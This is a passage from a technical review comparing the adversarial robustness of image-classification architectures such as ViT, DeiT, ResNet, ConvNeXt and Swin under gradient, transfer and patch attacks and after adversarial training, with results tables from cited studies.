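FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image still points toward higher loss after a full-sized step. If the loss curves sharply, the step can miss nearby adversarial examples, making the network look more robust than it is. This error can be larger for one architecture family than for another, so FGSM is a poor basis for comparing them.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ResNets did better under FGSM but ViTs did better under PGD. They attacked ViTs with 86 to 307 million parameters and ResNets with 23 to 965 million, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images and a budget of one grey level. Their PGD took eight steps, each an eighth of a grey level. PGD is the stronger attack, so its ranking is more credible. That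 ranking also agrees with Singla and colleagues' comparison of ViT with BiT.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest the cause is ViT's stem, which applies one large linear map to each square patch of the image. This may coordinate the first gradient across a wide area, making FGSM's single step unusually effective against ViT. They did not test this explanation.

The ranking also depended on the training data. Without pretraining, the ViTs appeared more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. Among networks pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images, robustness to FGSM rose fairly steadily with model size, but robustness to PGD improved little beyond 300 million parameters.

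ConvNeXt is much more vulnerable to PGD than to FGSM. Gupta and Passerone attacked a ConvNeXt-L with 198 million parameters, trained on ImageNet-1K, using images from ten classes. With a budget of 0.1 for both attacks, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.4% under FGSM and to 8.4% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore greatly overstate the model's robustness.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the gradient isn't useful. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes gradients that are too small or too noisy, or that point in the wrong direction. The network still misclassifies some images close to the original, but the attack can't find them. Some defences mask gradients deliberately, but masking can also happen by accident.

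Rounding can accidentally make a gradient-based attack fail. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the computer can round the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients of this kind in a ResNet-20 and a small convolutional network trained to read marks on ballots. A modified version of AutoAttack's second loss solved the problem.

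Label smoothing, which is part of Inception-v3's training recipe, can also mask gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a network trained on noisy FGSM examples with smoothed labels that looked robust to PGD but was not. Inception-v3's ordinary training is very different, so this result is a reason to check the model for gradient masking but doesn't show that it has the problem.

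A third possible cause affects only ViT. A pixel can change the output of self-attention by changing a token's value or by changing the weights that decide how much each token counts. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) shows that the gradient through those weights can be close to zero. PGD then mainly changes the values and can miss perturbations that would redirect attention. Some of ViT's lead over ResNet under PGD might therefore come from a weakness in the attack.

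Several checks can reveal masking. Most of them appear in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021):

- PGD should succeed more often than FGSM.
- More steps should lower accuracy until it settles.
- Restarting PGD from other random points within the budget should find few new failures.
- Gradient-free attacks should not do better than gradient-based ones.
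- A larger budget should lower accuracy, eventually to zero.

The first check exposed masking in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024), which examined defences for ViTs adapted to new tasks by learning a few extra tokens. Gupta and Passerone's ConvNeXt-L passes that check but does less well on the last. If their budget of 0.1 is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it allows changes of up to 25 grey levels, more than six times the standard budget. A well-tuned attack of that size should reduce accuracy to almost zero, so the remaining 8.4% probably reflects a weak version of PGD.

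### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under AutoAttack

Early claims that transformers were more robust often relied on unequal comparisons, such as ViT-B with 86 million parameters against ResNet-50 with 25 million. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs, without pretraining, and ran AutoAttack on the validation images.

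| AutoAttack's budget | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.001 | 22.1 | 17.8 |
| 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DeiT-S leads by 4.3 points at a budget of 0.001, which is only about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Saving the altered picture as an 8-bit file would round every value back to the original and remove the attack. At 4/255, a budget about 16 times larger, both networks fail completely, so neither leads.

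DeiT-S's small lead may not come from attention. The two networks match in size, data, number of epochs and clean accuracy, but ResNet-50 was trained with SGD and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix.

Later work has not overturned the result. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues, which also found that ordinarily trained transformers do not necessarily do better under attack. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews tests by Mahmood and colleagues in which two strong attacks, PGD and C&W, brought the accuracy of both ViTs and convolutional networks close to zero. C&W searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

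ResNet can do better under other kinds of perturbation. Mondal and Jagtap describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues that split images into waves of different frequencies and shifted the waves' phase (their position) instead of changing pixels directly. ViT, DeiT and Swin lost accuracy faster than ResNet. A small advantage under pixel attacks therefore doesn't show that a model is more robust to adversarial attacks in general.

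### Transfer between families

An attacker without access to the target network can compute the attack on another network, called the surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried this in both directions, using their one-level PGD on networks pretrained on JFT-300M. The table gives the target's accuracy on the altered images, with the change from its clean accuracy in brackets.

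| ViT | ResNet | Parameters (millions) | ResNet's accuracy under ViT's attack (%) | ViT's accuracy under ResNet's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | 86; 45 | 79.7 (−2.5) | 85.2 (−0.4) |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50, three times as wide | 86; 207 | 82.2 (−1.7) | 80.9 (−0.3) |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet-101, three times as wide | 307; 401 | 84.3 (−1.8) | 85.8 (−0.6) |
| ViT-L/32 | ResNet-152, four times as wide | 307; 965 | 85.4 (−0.7) | 86.5 (−0.2) |

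No target loses more than 2.5 points, so these attacks hardly transfer. They transfer slightly better from ViT to ResNet than from ResNet to ViT. Size doesn't explain this, because the ResNet is the larger network in three of the four pairs.

Either network still fails when the attacker uses that network's gradients, so poor transfer does not make it robust. An attacker who suspects the target is a ViT can also compute the attack on another ViT. Mondal and Jagtap report that combining a ViT with a BiT network improves protection against transferred attacks, because one perturbation seldom fools both. An attacker who expects this combination can compute a single perturbation against several surrogates from both families.

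The attacks have also improved. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many of them under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images reduced to 224 pixels, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT (%) | Swin (%) |
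|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

I-FGSM is PGD started from the original image. It fools ResNet-50 about twice as often as FGSM does, but transfers worse to every other network in the table. Its repeated steps seem to exploit details of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share.

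MI-FGSM reduces this problem with momentum, a running total of past gradients:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

μ sets how much of the old total g remains at each step. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, makes every step add the same amount. The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of g rather than that of the latest gradient. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby images, and the later method GRA transfers much better.

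GRA fools ViT 46.3% of the time, six times as often as I-FGSM. ViT is still the hardest of these targets to fool, but its resistance to I-FGSM is a poor guide to how it handles better attacks. The figures include images that a target would have misclassified without an attack, so they slightly overstate the attacks' effect.

Other recent attacks transfer between families even more successfully. An attack in *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) succeeds 93.6% of the time on average against a mix of convolutional networks and transformers, with DeiT-B as the surrogate and the same budget of 16/255. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for changes in the compressed code of an image generator, which tends to produce broad patterns rather than fine pixel noise. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it succeeds 98.4% of the time on average against a set of networks that includes Inception-v3, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

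Attacks computed on a ConvNeXt can also transfer to a ViT. Gupta and Passerone used PGD on a ConvNeXt to create adversarial images and gave them to ImageBind, a ViT-based model that links images with text, sound and other data. The accuracy of a simple classifier using ImageBind's features fell from 100% to 74.8% on ten classes. The attack budget was again 0.1, so the result doesn't show that invisible changes would transfer as well.

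The surrogate's training also affects how well attacks transfer. Awad and colleagues found that ordinarily trained targets had 26.6% accuracy under attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates, compared with 32.9% under attacks computed on ordinarily trained ones.

### Inception-v3 in transfer research

Inception-v3 was the usual surrogate and target in early work on transfer attacks, and it still influences experiments, though it is less popular as a classifier than it was. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 test images are 299 pixels wide, the size Inception-v3 takes. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) uses images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and tests GoogLeNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 alongside ConvNeXt-B and several transformers.

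Researchers have refined transfer attacks against the same few networks for years. This makes new attacks easier to compare with old ones, but the attacks may suit those networks, including Inception, better than unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues also used smaller images, which may have put Inception-v3 at a further disadvantage.

As with ResNet, transfer between Inception and ViT is uneven. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks computed on Inception-v3 fool ViT-B/16 much less often than attacks computed on ViT-B/16 fool Inception-v3. When computed on a transformer, three of the attacks fooled Inception-v3 between 73.5% and 79.8% of the time.

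Those attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, transfer far less well. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) tests targeted attacks that produce new images of an object instead of keeping to small pixel changes. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, the best attack succeeded on ConvNeXt itself 94.7% of the time, but none made Inception-v3 output the target label more than 1.3% of the time. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the highest rate on Inception-v3 was 0.6%. Inception-v3 may still have mislabelled many of these images, because these rates count only the target label.

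### Texture patches

A patch attack can change a small part of the image by any amount, instead of changing every pixel slightly. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of an image with four patches taken from a collection of textures. Under this attack, ResNet-50 had 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S had 47.7%.

The 28-point gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have equal clean accuracy, may not be due to attention, because DeiT-S had trained with three augmentations that ResNet-50 had not. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three.

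| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None of the three | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
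| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

CutMix alone raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.4 points and puts it ahead of DeiT-S, probably because the pasted pieces teach the network to classify partly covered objects. But adding Mixup to CutMix lowers accuracy under the attack from 49.1% to 39.8%.

The fairest comparison is between the two networks trained with all three augmentations, which differ by less than a point. The training recipe therefore explains nearly all of the gap under this attack. With ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 scored 34.5%, and DeiT-S scored 5.6 points less.

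A patch designed for a transformer might do more damage than these textures. *Give Me Your Attention* identifies the attention weights themselves as a weakness. A patch that attracts attention from the rest of the image can affect tokens far outside the area it covers. Bai and colleagues' attack wasn't designed to do this, so DeiT-S's 47.7% may overstate its robustness to patches.

Patches also transfer between model families. *Vision Transformers* (2025) applied realistic patches, originally made to fool convolutional object detectors, to ViT classifiers and found the classifiers vulnerable. But the experiment did not include harmless or random patches for comparison, so some of the errors may have come from covering part of the picture.

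### Self-supervised backbones

Self-supervised training changes how vulnerable a backbone is, and the effect differs between families. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K images, mostly without labels. DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, and MoCo v3 both teach a network to produce similar features for different versions of the same photograph. The table gives the share of clean accuracy lost, averaged over many attacks.

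| Training method | Backbone | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | 55 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 55 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 42 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 46 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT, similar in size to ResNet-50 | 61 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B | 51 |

ViT is more robust than ResNet when both are trained with DINO, but less robust when both are trained with MoCo v3. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-50, which could explain its lead with DINO, but it has the same size advantage with MoCo v3 and still does worse. Neither family is more robust in general, even when both are trained on the same images.

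The averages make all these networks look more robust than they are. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the images and another fools it on the other half. The average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can choose between the two for each image can fool the network on every image. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for averaging this way. Çağatan and colleagues' average also includes universal perturbations, which apply the same pattern to every image instead of tailoring it to each one.

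ResNet-50 loses the same share of its accuracy under attack whether it is trained with DINO or with supervision. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), that DINO protects classifiers against adversarial examples no better than supervised training does.

DINOv2's much larger training set doesn't seem to make it robust to gradient-based attacks. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes it as extremely vulnerable to a form of PGD that uses no labels and pushes the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values. The attacker doesn't need to know what the final layer does, so one altered image could disrupt several systems that share the backbone. DINOv2 was among the most stable networks in Shifman and Weiss's tests of small shifts, but that stability evidently doesn't protect it from this attack.

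## Adversarial training and the choice of architecture

Adversarial training, the standard defence against gradient-based attacks, trains a network on adversarial examples that are recomputed as its weights change. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, AutoAttack reduces an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 or DeiT-S to 0.0% accuracy, while adversarially trained networks keep from 26% to more than 60%. Much of that variation comes from the training recipe and small design choices, such as the activation function and the stem.

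### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each training image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training images x with labels y, δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the minimisation outside them.

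Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a short attack. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run one to three steps of PGD on each image, within the budget.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on them.
4. Discard the altered images, because an attack on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

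Each PGD step takes about as much compute as a weight update, because both need a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) therefore treat 50 epochs with two PGD steps as roughly equal in compute to 75 epochs with one step or 37.5 with three.

### ResNet-50 with GELU matches DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with perturbations of up to 4/255 and one PGD step per image. They also trained a ResNet-50 with its ReLU replaced by GELU, the activation function DeiT-S uses.

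| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 5 steps (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

ResNet-50 with ReLU trails DeiT-S by nine points under AutoAttack, but with GELU it matches DeiT-S. GELU's advantage over ReLU is 9.1 points under AutoAttack but only 5.3 under five steps of PGD, a weaker attack that understates the benefit.

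Other teams later retested the GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on different samples of ImageNet images. Singh and colleagues found DeiT-S ahead by one point on 5,000 images. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, found ResNet-50 ahead by 1.1 points on 1,000 images. The two networks do seem to be tied, although their training recipes again differed.

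Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to GELU's smoothness, citing a 2020 study by Xie and colleagues. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, so even a small change in an input, from −0.1 to 0.1, can switch it. GELU's slope rises only from 0.42 to 0.58 over that interval. Each step of adversarial training uses gradients both to find the perturbation and to update the weights. With ReLU, the gradient at the original image can poorly predict the loss a short distance away, which probably weakens the training attack and makes the weight updates more erratic.

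Bai and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 with parts of the transformer's recipe, and only the GELU activation helped. Training collapsed when they switched to the AdamW optimizer, and it became unstable with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix.

### Why DeiT-S collapsed

DeiT-S had the opposite problem. When first adversarially trained with its usual three augmentations, it reached only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. Bai and colleagues concluded that the training images had become too hard to learn, because each combined an attack with heavy distortion, blending and pasting. They then phased the augmentation in over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's strength from 1 to 9, and accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

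Dropping the strong augmentation and using ResNet's SGD recipe also stopped the collapse, but clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the phased augmentation, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 8.4 points lower. Without strong augmentation, DeiT-S overfits. SGD also works poorly for attention layers, because their gradients vary greatly in size and SGD, unlike AdamW, does not adjust the step for each weight.

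Both kinds of instability seem to depend on the initial weights. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation when it started from random weights. When they started from ordinarily trained weights, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch, even with small ViTs. Croce and Hein also started from ordinarily trained weights when they trained a GELU ResNet-50 with AdamW, and their model matched Bai and colleagues' version.

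### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt under attack

Liu, Mao and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt in a series of steps, one of which, replacing ReLU with GELU, barely changed clean accuracy. Croce and Hein repeated the steps with adversarial training to see which ones affect robustness. They trained each design normally, then adversarially for 16 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255. They tested on 1,000 images with the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

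The networks were also tested against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which were not used in training. The budget of 4/255 is an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the change to each colour value separately. An ℓ2 budget caps the square root of the sum of squared changes. On a 224×224-pixel image, an ℓ2 budget of 2 lets the attacker change every value by about 1.3 grey levels, or change four values all the way from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, so a budget of 75 lets the attacker change 75 values from 0 to 1.

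| Design | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | ℓ2, 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With 3, 3, 9, 3 blocks per stage | 62.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| With GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With depthwise filters and more channels | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| With a patchify stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With a patchify stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| With a patchify stem, GELU, depthwise filters and more channels | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
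| As above, plus 3, 3, 9, 3 blocks per stage | 66.3 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| Plus blocks wide in the middle | 66.0 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Plus fewer activation and normalisation layers | 64.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Plus LayerNorm | 62.6 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| Plus separate layers for shrinking the grid | 64.1 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| Full ConvNeXt-T minus Layer Scale | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Full ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

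After adversarial training, ConvNeXt-T is 9.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under the attack used in training. Its clean accuracy before adversarial training was only 0.9 points higher, which can't explain much of the gap.

Using GELU and the patchify stem together raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 5.3 points, whereas GELU alone raises it by 1.5 and the stem alone lowers it by 0.7. The gain from GELU alone is much smaller than in Bai and colleagues' experiment. With 1,000 test images, differences of about a point may be due to chance, but a 5.3-point gain is unlikely to be.

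The stem more than doubles ResNet-50's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, from 16.7% to 35.4%. Croce and Hein suggest, without having tested the idea, that the stem acts as a form of dimension reduction, because each position in its output depends on a separate small set of pixels. For a perturbation of d values, the ℓ2 size is at most √d times the ℓ∞ size. That factor is 388 for the whole image but only 6.9 for the 48 values in a 4 by 4 square. If the stem in effect splits the attack into pieces this small, training against one type of perturbation should carry over better to the other.

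Later changes have less consistent effects. Making the blocks wide in the middle lowers ℓ2 accuracy by 10.4 points, and the next change restores most of the loss. Layer Scale, a set of learned multipliers on each block's output, raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points but lowers ℓ2 accuracy by 7.2, so a design choice can evidently improve robustness to one attack while reducing robustness to another.

Croce and Hein then trained three of the designs for 100 epochs and compared them with Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S. In two of the tests, the attacker could change pixels by any amount, but only within a 16 by 16 patch in one test and a two-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image in the other.

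| Network | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Patch (%) | Frame (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, patchify stem and depthwise filters | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

ConvNeXt-T leads ResNet-50 by 9.5 points on the ℓ∞ attack, and the new stem and depthwise filters account for 7.3 of those points. DeiT-S has the lowest accuracy on that attack but the highest on the ℓ2, ℓ1 and frame attacks, so it ties with the GELU ResNet-50 only on the attack that both networks were trained against.

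Croce and Hein's patch attack reduced an ordinarily trained DeiT-S to 0.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 to 1.2%, with one patch covering 0.5% of the image. Their attack tries hundreds of positions and optimises the patch's content at the most promising ones. The 47.7% accuracy that DeiT-S kept under Bai and colleagues' texture patches therefore doesn't show that it resists patch attacks in general. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave both networks some protection, although it included no patches.

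### A convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues replaced the patchify stem of ViT and ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, which produces the same grid size through layers of overlapping filters. ViT's version has four layers with stride 2, and ConvNeXt-T's has two layers of 3×3 filters with stride 2. LayerNorm and GELU follow each layer. The change adds 0.7 million parameters to ViT-S and almost none to ConvNeXt-T.

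Every network was adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels, using a two-step attack at 4/255, and the recipe was improved in stages. The first version started from random weights, used random crops as the only augmentation, and ran for 50 epochs. The second started from weights produced by ordinary training on ImageNet-1K. The third added heavy augmentation, and the fourth extended adversarial training to 300 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

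| Network and stem | ℓ∞, basic recipe (%) | Ordinary training first | Plus heavy augmentation | Plus 300 epochs | Final clean (%) | Final ℓ2 (%) | Final ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patchify | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 | 72.4 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 72.7 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S, patchify | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 | 69.2 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
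| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 72.5 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

The training recipe adds 11.5 to 13.7 points of ℓ∞ accuracy to each network, more than any difference between the designs. With the final recipe, the convolutional stem adds 4.1 points to ViT-S and 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T, which cuts ConvNeXt's lead from 4.6 points to 1.4. The stem helps more against unseen attacks, adding more than ten points to both networks under the ℓ2 attack.

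This result is compatible with Croce and Hein's finding that a patchify stem raised ℓ2 accuracy. Their patchify stem replaced ResNet's single layer of 7 by 7 filters and its max pooling. Singh and colleagues' convolutional stem has neither, so a patchify stem can be better than ResNet's stem but worse than theirs. Singh and colleagues also replaced InternImage's convolutional stem with a patchify stem, which left ℓ∞ accuracy unchanged and lowered ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy. It remains unclear why the convolutional stem helps so much with unseen attacks.

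ConvNeXt's remaining lead over ViT on the ℓ∞ attack doesn't seem to come from convolution itself. Singh and colleagues tested a small ConvNeXt with ViT's layout, which keeps a constant 14 by 14 grid, and about 22 million parameters. It scored 44.2% against ViT-S's 44.0% when both used patchify stems, and 45.9% against 48.1% when both used convolutional stems. ConvNeXt-T's smaller initial patches and shrinking grid are more likely explanations for its lead, although it also has about six million more parameters.

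The larger networks, with 87 to 89 million parameters, show a clearer division between the families.

| Network and stem | Epochs | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, patchify | 50 | 75.6 | 54.3 | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional | 50 | 75.3 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 24.8 |
| ViT-B, patchify | 50 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 33.1 |
| ViT-B, convolutional | 50 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 31.2 |
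| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional | 250 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B, convolutional | 250 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |

After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points on the attack used in training, while ViT-B leads by 7.2 and 8.7 points on the two unseen attacks. Singh and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither family is clearly better. An engineer who can't predict the type of attack would have reason to prefer ViT.

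The stem matters less at this size. It adds almost nothing to ConvNeXt-B's ℓ∞ accuracy and 1.5 points to its ℓ2 accuracy. It lowers ViT-B's ℓ1 accuracy by almost two points.

Image resolution also affects these scores. When Singh and colleagues tested the same ConvNeXt-B at 256 pixels, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3% and its clean accuracy rose by one point, even though a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. At a budget of 8/255, however, robust accuracy fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320. Another 25 epochs of training at that budget raised robust accuracy at 224 pixels to 33.2%.

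### The ImageNet leaderboard in 2026

Transformers whose token grid shrinks with depth hold first place among robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench, and ConvNeXts are close behind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 30 networks in its ImageNet ranking at a perturbation size of 4/255. The highest entry is a modified Swin-L with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The newest entries date from 2024, so the ranking describes the field two years ago.

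*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives comparable figures for four adversarially trained networks, all tested on the same 1,000 images at 224 pixels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

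Swin-L scores 20 points higher than ResNet-101, but it has more than four times as many parameters, and ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule. ViT-B is also less than half the size of either of the two leaders. Its score depends heavily on the training recipe. Singh and colleagues list three versions with a patchify stem from different teams, with scores from 43.0% to 53.5%.

Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are a fairer comparison, because they are nearly the same size and both trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation. Swin leads by 2.2 points. At the base size, with about 88 million parameters each, Singh and colleagues report 56.2% for Swin-B and 55.8% for a ConvNeXt-B from the same team. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute Swin's result to its combination of self-attention and feature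 maps that shrink with depth. ConvNeXt also has shrinking feature maps and does nearly as well without self-attention, so attention can explain only a small part of Swin's result.

The top ImageNet entry's score may be slightly too high. It uses MeanSparse, which adds an operator to a robust network after training to make its features sparser. A MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A further attack that works around the added operator's gradient lowers this to 73.10%. The ImageNet entry could have the same weakness.

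The ranking of backbones is very different on CIFAR-10. Wide ResNets, which have more channels than the original design, hold almost all the top places on RobustBench, and many of them were trained on millions of synthetic images. The best XCiT ranks 44th. Swin's lead on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence for choosing a backbone for small images.

The ImageNet ranking also omits the highest published result, 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports for its one-billion-parameter network. The network trained on about one billion images, first with low-compute adversarial pretraining and then with a more intensive final stage. If the 71.0% was measured at the standard perturbation budget of 4/255, it is almost nine points above the leaderboard's best, probably because of scale rather than a new backbone.

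### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust network's clean accuracy without that of its ordinarily trained counterpart. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 30 robust ImageNet networks with published figures for the same or the closest architecture. The robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average, and the largest gap was 20.5 points. The average clean accuracy of the robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, partly because the networks themselves improved.

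Bunzel's baseline makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller for some older designs, because for networks in PyTorch's library he used the original weights instead of those from newer recipes. Bai and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 with GELU is 8.7 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 with the original PyTorch weights, but 11.4 points less accurate than the one Liu, Mao and colleagues trained with a modern recipe. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy falls by a similar amount with Singh and colleagues' training, from 82.1% to about 72.4%.

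Robustness can reduce accuracy because a robust network has to ignore evidence that is useful on clean images but that an attacker can reverse. Suppose 100 colour values are each 0.01 above a neutral level in pictures of one class and 0.01 below it in pictures of another. The differences from neutral sum to +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, which is useful evidence on clean images. An attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255, or about 0.0157, can subtract that amount from every value and turn +1 into −0.57.

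### Natural robustness and spurious cues

Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on new kinds of images that nobody has attacked. Liu, Dong and colleagues built ARES-Bench to compare the robustness of 55 ImageNet networks to distribution shift and adversarial attack. They tested the networks on seven datasets with natural or artificial shifts, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and against white-box and transfer attacks. For a given architecture, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on most of the shifted datasets. Pretraining on more data, or with self-supervision, did significantly improve accuracy on shifted images.

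ARES-Bench measures accuracy over a range of budgets instead of at one. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that this resolves an apparent contradiction between two earlier studies that used different budgets. One study found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while the other found no advantage.

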